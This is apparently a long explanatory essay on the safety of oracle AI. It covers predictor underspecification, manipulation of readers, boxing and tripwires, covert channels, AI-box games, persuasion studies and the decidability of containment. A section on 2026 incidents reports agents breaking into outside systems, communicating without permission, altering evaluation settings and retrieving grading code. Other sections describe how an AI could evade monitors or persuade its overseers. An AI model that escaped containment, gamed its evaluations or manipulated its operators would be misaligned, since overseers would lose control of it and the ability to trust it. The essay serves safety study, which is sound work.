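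The argument has another limit, even for pure predictors. Past data contain no cases where the system's forecast affected the outcome, so training on them neither rewards the system for taking its influence into account nor penalizes it for being ready to do so.

### Predictors that agree about the past

Several kinds of predictor can fit the same training data perfectly and behave differently once people start using their answers, just as many curves can pass through the same ten points on a graph but may go in very different directions after the last one. In statistical terms, the data underspecify the predictor. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* sorts the possibilities along four axes, which the table illustrates with a forecast of wheat prices.

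| Axis | Safer predictor | Riskier predictor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Counterfactual or factual | Forecasts the price as if nobody would see the forecast | Forecasts the price given that traders will see it |
| Myopic or non-myopic | Considers only the current forecast | Gives a worse forecast now to get easier questions later |
| Foresight or hindsight | Tries to be accurate when it makes the forecast | Later uses other answers to make the old forecast come true |
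| Causal or acausal | Considers only the effects of its own answer | Also considers what its choice implies about the answers of similar systems |

To illustrate the last axis, suppose a thousand banks use copies of one forecaster. Each copy's answer may barely affect the market, but the copies run the same program, so they will all give the same answer. An acausal predictor takes this into account and can act as if it were choosing for all of them. It might therefore give a slightly worse forecast because a thousand such forecasts would make the market easier to predict. Hudson and Treutlein warn that this could undo the benefits of myopia, since a predictor could "cooperate" in this way with its own past and future versions.

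The safest system would ignore every way its answer could affect the world. Some researchers call this property consequence-blindness. They think it is unlikely to arise by default, and they don't know how to train for it. They are more hopeful about myopia, which may well be the default, though they know of no way to guarantee or test for it.

There is also some reason to expect honest reports. A predictor that states its real probabilities only has to work them out, while one that maximizes its score must also calculate which report would score best. On past data, which a forecast can't affect, that extra calculation always gives the honest answer under a proper scoring rule. Training might therefore favor the simpler system, which would have no preference between a self-fulfilling forecast of 80% and one of 30%.

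Testing on more historical data can't settle these questions, because all the predictors would give the same answers. Developers would have to observe the system in situations where its answers matter, when a mistake could already do harm.

### Predicting other minds

A predictor without goals can still produce the output of something that has them. A language model estimates what text is likely to appear in a given context, which requires estimating who or what wrote it. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of an exceptionally strong game of chess. A human champion must have played such a game in 1990, but by 2022 the player was almost certainly a computer. As AI improves, a predictor asked for outstanding work becomes more likely to imitate an AI.

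The danger is greatest when people ask for something far beyond current human ability. A researcher might prompt a model with the title of a paper from next year that completely solves the problem of making AI safe. Suppose the model assigns a probability of 1 in 10,000 that people will write such a paper by then, and 1 in 1,000 that a misaligned superintelligence will exist and publish a fake one to mislead its readers. The prompt treats the paper as real, and the fake is ten times as likely to exist as the genuine one, so an accurate predictor will usually write the fake.

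The model could cause harm this way without being superintelligent. Hubinger and colleagues compare it to a person doing their best to act as a malicious superintelligence would. The imitation would be imperfect, but taking that person's advice would still be unwise.

Careful wording reduces the risk. A user could ask what researchers would write in a world where a disaster had destroyed the factories that make computer chips, so that nobody could build a powerful AI. But if the model already assigns a 1 in 1,000 chance to a hidden superintelligence that can fake the evidence, it will treat any scenario less likely than that as probably faked. Developers could remove AI-written text from the training data, but the model might still predict that a misaligned AI would persuade people to write what it wanted.

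Hubinger and colleagues' most practical advice is to ask only for what a group of very capable people could achieve under ideal conditions in perhaps five years. Answers within that limit would still be extremely useful, but users would give up the superhuman answers that are the main attraction of an oracle.

The argument assumes that a model treats a request as evidence about a real document, and current models may not. Hubinger and colleagues found that when they asked GPT-3.5 for text from the future, it seemed to write from the standpoint of the present. But even with ordinary prompts, a chatbot is predicting an AI, because its usual task is to write what an AI assistant would say. The experiment by Tice and colleagues suggests that the examples of AI in its training text influence its predictions of what an assistant would say.

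### Agents inside an ideal predictor

In 2016 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that agents could influence even a mathematically ideal predictor. This predictor, Solomonoff induction, considers every computer program that could have produced the data so far. It gives a program *n* bits long a weight of about 2⁻ⁿ, so each extra bit halves the weight. These weights form the universal prior.

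Some short programs simulate entire universes, because simple physical laws can have very complex results. Intelligent beings might evolve in one of these universes and realize that someone elsewhere is using the universal prior to make decisions. They could then make their universe output the same data that this person observes, and change the output at an important moment. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, an essay by Mark Xu, concludes that many programs will contain agents who try to influence the prior and succeed.

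In *Response to What does the universal prior actually look like*, a critic objects that the beings could not know which events in their universe count as its output, so intelligence would not help them do better than a random guess. Christiano replies that they could try many possibilities at once. The ordinary explanation of the data also needs a lot of information to single out one camera on Earth.

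*Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* objects on more practical grounds that no computer can calculate the universal prior, and that any predictor people could use would favor programs that run quickly, which would exclude simulations of whole universes. A commenter replies that the beings wouldn't need a full simulation, just as one of ten experts advising a government can learn to influence it without building a copy of it.

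*Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* is by a former skeptic who now finds the argument harder to dismiss, because Solomonoff induction doesn't account for the predictor being part of the world. The author still guesses that the universal prior is probably not malign in practice.

The concern with real systems is that a predictor may learn to consider a very wide range of explanations for its data, including that someone is simulating it. Hubinger and colleagues would prefer a predictor that treats its data as coming from a specific physical source, such as a known set of websites, and never considers alternatives. They doubt that careful questions could ensure this, and expect developers would have to examine the network's internal workings to be confident of it.

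## Can a superhuman question-answerer be kept isolated?

Developers who can't be sure that an oracle has no goals of its own may try to isolate it, so that any goals it has do little harm. In a 2012 paper, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom considered several ways to do this and found that each is useful but can fail. Developers can seal the machine in a room, withhold information from it, keep it in a simulated world, compare its answers with those of other oracles, and restrict the people who read its output.

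### The sealed room

To isolate an oracle physically, developers would put its computer in a guarded building with no network connection and no machinery it could operate. Its only link to the outside would be a narrow channel to a screen, where a few people would read its answers. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom recommend this because it doesn't interfere with any other precaution. They want several overlapping security systems, automated where possible, because guards can be corrupt. But they don't think physical isolation is enough, because an oracle might use its own hardware in a way its builders never intended, and it could still influence the people who read its answers.

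Computer scientists have worked on a version of this problem since 1973, when Butler Lampson asked how to keep a program from passing information to anyone except its caller. In *The AI containment problem*, Roman Yampolskiy explains that Lampson distinguished legitimate channels, such as a text terminal, which designers build to carry information, from covert channels, which they never expected to carry any. For example, a program that controlled its computer's cooling fan could use the fan to send Morse code. Lampson also required operators to confine any untrusted program that the confined program calls. For an oracle, this might include the software that displays its answers.

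Disconnecting a system from the network also doesn't protect the tests that people run on it. In *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017) warn that a disconnected system could still falsify test results, interfere with the software that monitors it, or alter the hardware so that its changes persist. They also looked up the main products for confining software in a public database of security flaws. Researchers had found critical flaws in every product within the previous two years and were still finding more. Babcock and colleagues saw no reason to think any of these products could contain a system smarter than a human.

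### What the oracle knows

An oracle that knows little about people will be less able to manipulate them. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest withholding sensitive information, such as the backgrounds and personalities of its programmers and guards.

It is hard to keep an oracle ignorant of human psychology because people want to ask it about people. An oracle can't explain why patients stop taking a drug, for example, unless it knows something about patients. Keeping a language model ignorant is even harder because it learns from human writing. Developers can filter out a single topic, as Tice and colleagues did with discussion of AI, but almost everything people write contains some evidence of how people think. A model that had learned nothing about human psychology would therefore have learned very little about anything else.

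Keeping the oracle ignorant of its own security system is more practical. One common proposal is a tripwire, a hidden alarm that shuts the oracle down if it does something suspicious. Babcock and colleagues want barriers inside the container that prevent an AI from disabling its tripwires or learning what they are. They add that the alarm may have to censor its report of what happened, presumably because a message written to manipulate a guard could also manipulate the investigator who reads it later. This secrecy is hard to maintain over several generations of AI, because anything engineers publish about a security system may end up in the next model's training text.

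### A simulated world

Developers could go further and put the oracle in a virtual world, with no knowledge of the real one. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom think this might work for some abstract questions in mathematics and physics. For questions about politics or economics, the virtual world would have to resemble the real one closely, and the oracle could learn about people by studying it. The oracle might also work out that its world was a simulation and reason about who had built it. The three researchers still consider virtual worlds useful as one layer of protection among several, and as a place to test a system before trusting it.

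The philosopher David Chalmers argued that perfectly isolating an AI would make it useless. He imagined a "leakproof" virtual world from which nothing could escape. An AI inside it could be useful only by having some effect on people, and information leaks out as soon as anyone looks at what it is doing. Similarly, an oracle in a sealed room is safe if nobody reads its answers, but it is useful only if somebody does, and then it can influence that person. Chalmers added that information would also have to be kept from leaking in, because an AI that has read human texts can predict how its observers will react.

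### Comparing several oracles

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom also considered putting the same question to several oracles with very different goals. The oracles must not communicate, and the simplest way to prevent this is to run them one at a time. If each oracle lies to serve its own goals, the lies will probably differ, so agreement is evidence that the answer is true.

If three dishonest oracles each pick one of 100 false answers at random, the chance that all three pick the same one is 1 in 10,000. But if the only possible answers are "yes" and "no", there is just one false answer, so the three will always agree. Comparing oracles' answers is therefore most informative when many answers are possible. But such questions often need long answers, which give an oracle the most room to manipulate its readers.

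Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom raise further objections. Nobody has a good definition of "very different goals". An oracle that wants to avoid detection will try to guess what the others will say, and they may all settle on the same lie. Even oracles with nothing else in common might recommend the same harmful plan, since more power helps with almost any goal. A weaker oracle could check a stronger one's plans only if the gap in ability is small, because otherwise the stronger one could fool it. Developers train today's models on much of the same text, so these models may also agree simply because they make the same mistake.

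### Why an imperfect box may be worth having

Chalmers thought that a superintelligence that wanted to leave a virtual world almost certainly would. He was more hopeful about earlier and weaker systems, which people could observe for a while before deciding how far to trust them. Yampolskiy (2011), in *Leakproofing the singularity*, took up Chalmers's problem and proposed stricter rules for communicating with a confined AI. He considered secure long-term confinement unlikely, but hoped his rules would give researchers a little more time to find a permanent solution.

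Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy see containment as a means of testing. Their 2016 paper, *The AGI Containment Problem*, starts from the premise that careful developers will want to test an advanced AI thoroughly before they use it. They need a contained place to do this, because an AI that is dangerous to use may also be dangerous to test. In 2017 they called containment "not a long-term solution", but a way to develop systems with more reliable safety properties, such as a willingness to let people correct them. Virologists accept a similar risk when they study dangerous viruses in sealed laboratories, since no laboratory is perfectly sealed.

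An imperfect box is more useful if it has several different layers. If each of three barriers has a 10% chance of failing, and they fail independently, the chance that all three fail is 0.1%. Babcock and colleagues recommend combining dissimilar mechanisms so that a flaw in one doesn't compromise the others. Turchin (2021) models confinement on the safety engineering of nuclear power plants, which also have several levels of defense. He considers boxing a low-quality solution, but thinks it could stop some treacherous AIs if developers combined it with other measures.

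The figure of 0.1% depends heavily on the layers being independent, and often they aren't. If one operator can switch off all three barriers, an oracle needs only to persuade that operator. Convenience is another common cause of failure. Babcock and colleagues worry that a researcher might disable an essential part of a container because it got in the way of the work. A box's record of holding ten earlier systems doesn't help much either, because the box hasn't been tested against a more capable one.

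### The people who read the answers

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom thought most of the danger from an oracle would come through the people who deal with it. Operators can reduce this danger by separating roles, so that the person who reads the answers cannot change the security system. They can also require several people to approve any important decision, or reset the oracle after each answer.

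Suppose in any one conversation, an oracle has a 0.1% chance of persuading its reader to break a security rule. Over 1,000 conversations, the chance that it succeeds at least once is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. If two readers must both agree, and each decides independently, the chance over the same 1,000 conversations falls to about 0.1%. In practice, the second reader would reduce the risk by less, because an argument that persuades one careful person is more likely than average to persuade another.

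Separating roles cannot remove the reader's power to act on the answer, because the oracle's purpose is to give people answers they can act on. An oracle whose goal was to cause harm could do so without asking anyone to release it, by recommending a drug, a computer program or a policy whose dangers nobody noticed.

### The AI-box role-plays

In 2002, Yudkowsky met people who said they couldn't imagine any argument that would make them release a confined AI. He offered to play the AI himself. Yudkowsky and a "gatekeeper" talked for at least two hours in a private text chat, and if the gatekeeper hadn't released him by the end, Yudkowsky paid a small sum.

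He wrote down formal rules after the second game. The AI player can't offer real money or make real threats, but may otherwise say anything, including lies. The gatekeeper can refuse for any reason or none, but has to keep talking. The AI player decides the results of any test within the game, so if the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI player can say that it has provided one. The AI player wins only if the gatekeeper releases the AI voluntarily, so tricking the gatekeeper into typing the words doesn't count.

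Yudkowsky won the first game, against Nathan Russell in March 2002, with $10 at stake. He won the second, against David McFadzean in July, for $20. He later played three more for much higher stakes, after people began offering him thousands of dollars. He won the first of these and lost the other two, then stopped because he disliked how he behaved when he was losing.

Both players promised to reveal nothing except the outcome. Yudkowsky did not want people to read a transcript and decide they would have resisted. He has said only that he used no special trick. Because of the secrecy, nobody else can tell whether he won by finding a good argument, by exhausting the gatekeeper, or by persuading the gatekeeper that a surprising result would make people take AI risk seriously.

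Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". Even if he had chosen the gatekeepers at random, three wins in five games would be compatible with a true success rate from about 15% to 95%. The gatekeepers also knew that no real AI would escape. The gatekeeper who lost the third game later suggested that Yudkowsky couldn't beat anyone with a strong reason outside the game to win. Tuxedage, a pseudonymous player who charged gatekeepers to play, described losing two paid games, one after two and a half hours and about 13,000 words.

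These losses are just as hard to interpret. A real gatekeeper would have more reason to refuse than a player with a few hundred dollars at stake, but might also have more reason to agree, if the AI could really cure a dying relative. A person's failure to talk their way out is weak evidence of what a superintelligence could do. If the reports of wins are accurate, some people who felt sure they would refuse were mistaken.

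The rules also leave out the danger most relevant to an oracle. If the gatekeeper accepts a blueprint for a machine that a real AI could use to escape, the AI player still hasn't won.

### Measuring persuasion

Large experiments now give much better evidence of how well AI can change people's minds through text. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom talk with one of 19 language models about a political issue. The researchers told each model which position to argue for. Participants rated their agreement with that position on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. On average, opinions moved 9.4 points further toward the AI's assigned position than in a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

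Tailoring arguments to the individual added only about 0.4 points, although many people worry that AI will use personal information to manipulate them. Concentrating on facts and evidence helped more. A model told to do so moved opinions by 10.6 points, while one told simply to be as persuasive as possible moved them by 8.3.

Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 of the models' claims using another AI model, whose ratings they compared with those of professional fact-checkers, and rated 81% of the claims accurate. The methods that made a model more persuasive tended to make it less accurate. When they told one version of GPT-4o to concentrate on information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. They estimated that the most persuasive combination of methods would move opinions by 15.9 points, with about 30% of its claims inaccurate. But the falsehoods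 don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion, since telling another model to invent information made it less accurate but no more persuasive.

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) compared four models with people on the subject of immigration. The models' average effect was 0.203 on the study's scale, compared with 0.135 for the human comparison. Opinions about candidates may be harder to move. In *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*, Bailey and Torres (2025) describe a study in which a chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward Kamala Harris after talking to them for about six minutes.

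Skilled persuaders are a harder test for AI. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with people who had strong incentives to win, including debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. Their four experiments included 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The table shows how far each group moved political opinions, compared with a chat about an unrelated topic, and how much further the AI moved them.

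| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coached debaters had practiced against the AI that beat them and had seen what it would have said in their place. Still, no individual debater or online worker had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average.

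The AI's lead came from how much it could write. It averaged 294 words a message and replied in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. This gives some support to proposals to limit the length of an oracle's answers.

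Participants' feeling that an AI persuader had lied was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with the share of its claims that were false. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. Fact-checking an oracle's answers would therefore protect readers from false beliefs, but not from a misleading choice of true facts.

Changing someone's opinion is easier than getting them to act, and an operator causes harm only by acting. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, studied 14,779 people and found that AI increased the share who signed a real petition by 19.7 percentage points. They found no evidence that the AI's effects on attitudes and behavior were correlated, so a test of one can't replace a test of the other. In the experiments with expert persuaders, participants could give any part of a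 £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. The AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for professional canvassers.

Most of the effect wears off. In the 2025 experiments, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month. In the 2026 experiments, the AI's effect on opinions fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. Operators could therefore wait before acting on an important answer, but a few days might not be enough, and they would have to stop consulting the oracle in the meantime.

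These results don't show how often an oracle could persuade a trained operator to break a security rule. The participants were paid volunteers with no duty to resist, and signing a petition takes very little effort. An operator who expected manipulation would probably be harder to persuade. But the AI had only a few minutes with each person, and it was far from superintelligent.

### The incidents of 2026

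Several AI systems left their test environments in 2026 without having to persuade anyone. In July, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published in August, the AI evaluation organization METR reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated without permission and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored. According to OpenAI, five agents also ran commands on the company's own research computers on July 19, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code.

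OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot". In November, the *Los Angeles Times* reported that California had sued the company, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

Anthropic disclosed four incidents between July 30 and September 9 in which its Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. Testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no sign that they had tried to hide their actions. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had also entered another company's systems during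 a test, and *The Indian Express* reported in September that Google's Gemini had entered the systems of three companies.

In October, Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. The company considered the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. According to *Fortune*, one model had submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police complained that it took two months for anyone to detect and report it.

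### From agents to oracles

These incidents are weak evidence that an oracle would escape from a sealed room. The systems were agents with tools, which an oracle doesn't have, and in the cybersecurity tests people had asked them to attack computers. Anthropic's four cases began with an unintended internet connection, so they can't show what would have happened if the isolation had worked.

The human mistakes are more relevant. Leading AI companies wrongly believed they had isolated their systems. The same companies would probably build an oracle's box, and they could misconfigure that too. The box should be easier to inspect, because an oracle needs only one channel, while an agent needs many. But an error might also be harder to notice, since an oracle that influences its readers leaves no record of a break-in.

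The incidents also weaken the case for two of the 2012 methods. Anthropic's models did real damage partly because they believed they were in a simulation. Developers who often place a system in virtual worlds may teach it to treat the real world as a test. And if hundreds of supposedly isolated agents can find a way to cooperate, operators can't assume that several oracles will answer independently just because nobody gave them permission to communicate. Running the oracles at different times, with no shared storage, would remove the most obvious opportunities for them to cooperate.

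The persuasion experiments apply more directly to oracles than the break-ins do, because writing to people is the one thing an isolated oracle must be able to do. But in those experiments, the AI argued for positions it was given. An oracle with no goals might be just as persuasive and never use that ability to escape. Isolation can limit how much an oracle writes and who reads it, but it can't determine what the oracle is trying to achieve.

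## Is containment mathematically impossible?

No theorem shows that containment is impossible, despite the title of a well-known paper, *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021). The paper proves that no procedure can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether running it would harm people. But an oracle's developers need to judge only one program, which they can design with that in mind.

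### The halting problem

Some programs stop, or halt, and others run forever. A program that prints "hello" halts, and one that counts upward from 1 without limit does not. It is harder to tell whether a program halts if it searches for a counterexample to a mathematical conjecture and stops when it finds one, because anyone who knew would also know whether the conjecture is false. Running a program gives an answer only if it halts, because a program that is still running after a year may halt tomorrow. The halting problem is to find one procedure that takes any program and any input and always answers correctly, in a finite time, whether the program will halt on that input. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no such procedure exists. If someone had one, they could write a program called Contrary, which takes the text of a program and uses the procedure to find out whether that program halts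 when given its own text. Contrary then runs forever if the answer is "halts" and halts if the answer is "runs forever". The procedure's answer is therefore wrong when Contrary is given its own text.

### From halting to harm

Alfonseca and colleagues prove that anyone with a perfect detector of harm could solve the halting problem. The argument has four steps.

1. Suppose there is a procedure, Harm, that takes any program and any input, always finishes, and correctly answers whether running the program on that input would harm people.
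2. Take any program T and any input I. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that first runs T on I and then, if T halts, runs a routine that harms people. Running T is harmless in itself, because it is a pure calculation with no connection to the outside world.
3. If T halts on I, HaltHarm goes on to harm people. If T never halts, HaltHarm never gets past its first step and harms nobody.
4. Ask Harm about HaltHarm. "Yes" means that T halts on I, and "no" means that it runs forever. This works for every T and I, so Harm would solve the halting problem. Turing proved that nothing can, so Harm does not exist.

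The proof is correct, and it uses almost nothing about harm or intelligence. Replacing the harmful routine with one that prints the letter A gives a proof that no procedure can decide which programs print that letter. Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953 that, more generally, no procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program has a given property, if the property concerns what the program computes and some programs have it while others don't.

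Every procedure for judging harm must therefore give a wrong answer, or no answer, about some programs. People can still judge some programs correctly. For example, if T prints "hello" and stops, HaltHarm is obviously harmful.

### From the theorem to the title

To apply the theorem to superintelligent machines, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that such a machine can run any program, that its input may include any program, and that one of its available instructions harms people. They call a machine containable if some control strategy blocks its actions whenever there is reason to predict harm and allows them otherwise.

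This definition is much stricter than the ordinary meaning of containment because it forbids false alarms. Switching a machine off prevents it from doing harm but doesn't count as containment, because it also blocks harmless actions. The theorem rules out a perfect filter, but not one that blocks too much, which may be enough for someone trying to contain an AI.

The theorem is also about a machine that is unsafe by assumption, because it will run any program it receives, including a harmful one. Nobody can compute the complete list of inputs that would make this machine do harm. If a machine does no harm on any input, the correct answer to whether a given input will cause harm is always "no". Proving that a machine is harmless on every input may be very difficult, but the theorem doesn't rule it out.

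A time limit weakens the argument further. If operators stop every program after an hour, HaltHarm does harm only if T finishes within the hour, and anyone can find that out by running T for an hour. Real computers also have finite memory. A computer with *n* bits of memory has at most 2ⁿ states, so if it receives no new input, it must either halt within that many steps or repeat a state and loop forever. Whether it halts is therefore decidable in principle, but this method is impractical because even 300 bits allow about 2 × 10⁹⁰ states. In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), Melo, Máximo and colleagues conclude that designers should guarantee halting and alignment through a system's architecture instead of trying to test for alignment afterward.

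Fox (2024) objects in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* that Rice's theorem covers only what a program outputs, while containment also depends on how the program works. For example, a program could write a secret into memory, where someone watching could read it, then erase it and return a harmless answer. Fox expects containment in this wider sense to be undecidable but considers this unproven. His objection does little to weaken the HaltHarm argument, which doesn't rely on Rice's theorem.

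Alfonseca and colleagues accept that approximate methods exist. They write that, in the best case, people would have to live with an "arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate" when deciding whether a machine is harmful. Most safety engineers would welcome such a rate. The paper's abstract nevertheless calls the simulations needed for strict containment "theoretically (and practically) impossible".

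### Judging one program at a time

A month after the paper appeared, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at the University of Cambridge published *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), which points out that engineers want to know about particular programs, not arbitrary ones. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is predictable. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement.

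Designers have an advantage because they choose the program. A solution to the halting problem would have to work for every program, including Contrary, which is built to defeat it. For example, a designer could write a program that adds up a list of numbers by removing the first number, adding it to the total, and repeating until the list is empty. The program halts on every finite list because each step makes the list one item shorter. This one-sentence proof covers infinitely many inputs. A designer who can't find a proof for one version of a program can rewrite it until a proof is possible.

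CSER also rejects the assumption that a superintelligence must run arbitrary programs, since engineers could build one that doesn't. A person with pencil and paper can carry out the steps of any program, but people have reasons for choosing which calculations to do.

This reply answers the mathematical argument, but it is less reassuring about current AI. A typical language model always halts if its answers have a maximum length, because it does a limited amount of arithmetic for each word. But its behavior depends on billions of numbers set by training, which isn't designed to make proofs about its answers easy. CSER accepts that complex programs can have unintended consequences and calls this a great potential source of risk.

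### Rejecting whatever cannot be proved safe

A conservative checker approves a program only if it can prove that the program is safe, so it also rejects safe programs that are too hard for it to analyze. For example, if "safe" means that a program never sends anything over the network, the checker could approve only programs whose code contains no instruction to send.

| Program | Safe? | Verdict |
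| --- | --- | --- |
| Adds two numbers and prints the result | Yes | Approved |
| Sends the user's files to a stranger | No | Rejected |
| Searches for a counterexample to a true conjecture and sends a message if it finds one | Yes | Rejected |

This checker always finishes and never approves an unsafe program. It doesn't contradict the theorem, because a rejection doesn't reveal whether the program is unsafe. If someone gives it a version of HaltHarm that runs T and then sends a message, the checker rejects it whether or not T halts, so nobody can use the checker to solve the halting problem.

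A better checker might approve the third program by proving the conjecture. But any checker that always finishes and never approves an unsafe program must reject some safe ones. Otherwise it would classify every program correctly, which the theorem shows is impossible.

Some of the rejected programs would be useful. A checker that requires proof of halting may reject a program that searches for a mathematical proof until it finds one. A checker that must analyze all the code in advance would reject an oracle that writes and runs small programs for its calculations. A checker that requires proof that every answer is harmless would reject all of today's language models, even if some of them are harmless.

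Sometimes a rejection only means that the programmer has more work to do. Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier. According to Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025), users often have to add hints, such as a statement that stays true each time a loop repeats, before the verifier succeeds.

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) extends the impossibility argument to systems that rewrite themselves. Gumbau Mezquita proves that for certain kinds of self-modification, no algorithm can always predict whether a safe system will remain safe after its next change. Adding a second AI as a supervisor doesn't help, because that AI would need a supervisor too. He accepts that people could in principle check one fixed, finite system, though it might take impossibly long.

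He also proves that a system can fool any checker that only tests it on a finite number of inputs, by behaving well on those inputs and badly on all others. A checker that reads the code can do better, just as the proof about adding up a list covers every list without trying any of them. Developers could also apply the conservative rule to self-modification by allowing only changes that come with a proof of safety. An oracle avoids this problem if it can't modify itself and its operators reset it after each question.

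### What people can now prove

Formal verification means producing a computer-checkable proof that a program has a stated property. It used to take a great deal of work. According to Dafny, the proofs for CompCert, a verified compiler for the C programming language, are eight times as long as the compiler. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years.

AI has greatly reduced the effort this work takes. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries, in a project with the company Theorem. In some cases, Claude first had to fix bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for bugs by running software on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs.

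EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs covering 239 entry points where a test program passes data to a library. The proofs show that the compiled test programs exit normally, without a crash or memory error, on any input under 64 megabytes. Testing could never cover all of these inputs, because there are more than 2 to the power of 500 million of them.

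Smith (2026) puts the length of the proofs at 180 million lines in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source*, while Keles (2026) puts it at a billion in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*. Nobody has to read them, because the proof checker rejects any invalid proof, as Kleppmann (2025) notes in *Prediction*. Developers could therefore let an AI they don't trust write proofs about the software that confines it.

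These proofs rely on a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reports a proof covering an entire program on x86 processors, which are more widely used and harder to model. All of these proofs apply to real computers only as far as their models are accurate.

Errors can also occur in parts of a system that the proofs don't cover. jmason.ie's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) describes testing a formally verified program with Claude's help. The program's own code had no memory errors in 105 million runs, but the tests found two bugs that the proofs didn't cover. Tolmach and Klaus argue in *The proof is in the spec* (2026) that as proofs get easier to produce, the main difficulty becomes deciding what to prove.

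Engineers might prove that the software between an oracle and its screen passes on only text, or that a reset erases everything the oracle has stored. Such proofs would make isolation more reliable in practice. But a proof that models only a processor's calculations does not cover signals sent through its cooling fan, or an engineer who plugs in the wrong cable.

### Why harm is harder to define than a crash

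A crash happens inside a computer, so engineers can define it in terms of memory and instructions. For example, they can require that a program never read memory outside the area assigned to it. But to state formally that an answer harms nobody, they would need a mathematical description of who will read it, what those people will do, and how their actions will affect everyone else. Nobody can tell by examining an oracle's code whether the answer "Take 20 milligrams a day" will cure a patient, kill one who has kidney disease, or have no effect because the patient ignores it.

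People also disagree about what counts as harm. Fox quotes the philosopher Derek Leben, who asks whether it harms people to insult them, lie to them or trespass on their property. Leben adds that some actions are only likely to cause harm, so a definition needs a threshold of likelihood. Every action could lead to harm, so a machine that had to avoid any risk of harm could do nothing. Even with a threshold, someone would have to decide whether a vaccine that saves 10,000 people and seriously injures one is harmful.

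Alfonseca and colleagues assume that people can state precisely what a control strategy should prevent. This is a fair assumption in an impossibility proof, because it makes the task easier and the task is still impossible. But producing that precise statement is probably the larger obstacle. Even if every program halted and computers could check any formal statement instantly, engineers still wouldn't have a formal statement of "harms humans" to check.

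### Yampolskiy's wider argument

*On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) argues that people can't fully control advanced AI, for reasons that go beyond the halting problem. Yampolskiy imagines a passenger who tells a self-driving car, "Please stop the car!" Under what he calls explicit control, the car stops immediately, even in the middle of a highway. Under implicit control, it pulls over at the first safe place. Under aligned control, it infers that the passenger wants a restroom and drives to a rest stop. Under delegated control, it stops at a gym without waiting for a command, because it predicts that the passenger would benefit from a workout. The passenger has the most control over the first car, whose literal obedience is dangerous, and none over the last. Yampolskiy concludes that none of these arrangements can guarantee both safety and control.

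His proof about explicit control uses the order "Disobey!", which a machine can't obey without disobeying. This shows that no machine can obey every order, but it is weak evidence of danger. A calculator displays an error message when asked to divide by zero, and an oracle could similarly reply that an order makes no sense.

Yampolskiy also cites a theorem from control theory that the best regulator of a system must contain a model of it, and argues that people can't model a superintelligence. How much this matters depends on how closely they need to regulate it, since someone can lock a chess champion in a room without being able to model how the champion plays.

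He acknowledges that people can verify and fully control a simple program that plays tic-tac-toe. He worries mainly about the worst case, a superintelligence that repeatedly improves itself. He thinks people can make AI safer but never completely safe, and that anything less than complete safety is inadequate when humanity's survival is at stake. Researchers who try to put an upper limit on the probability of harm reject that standard.

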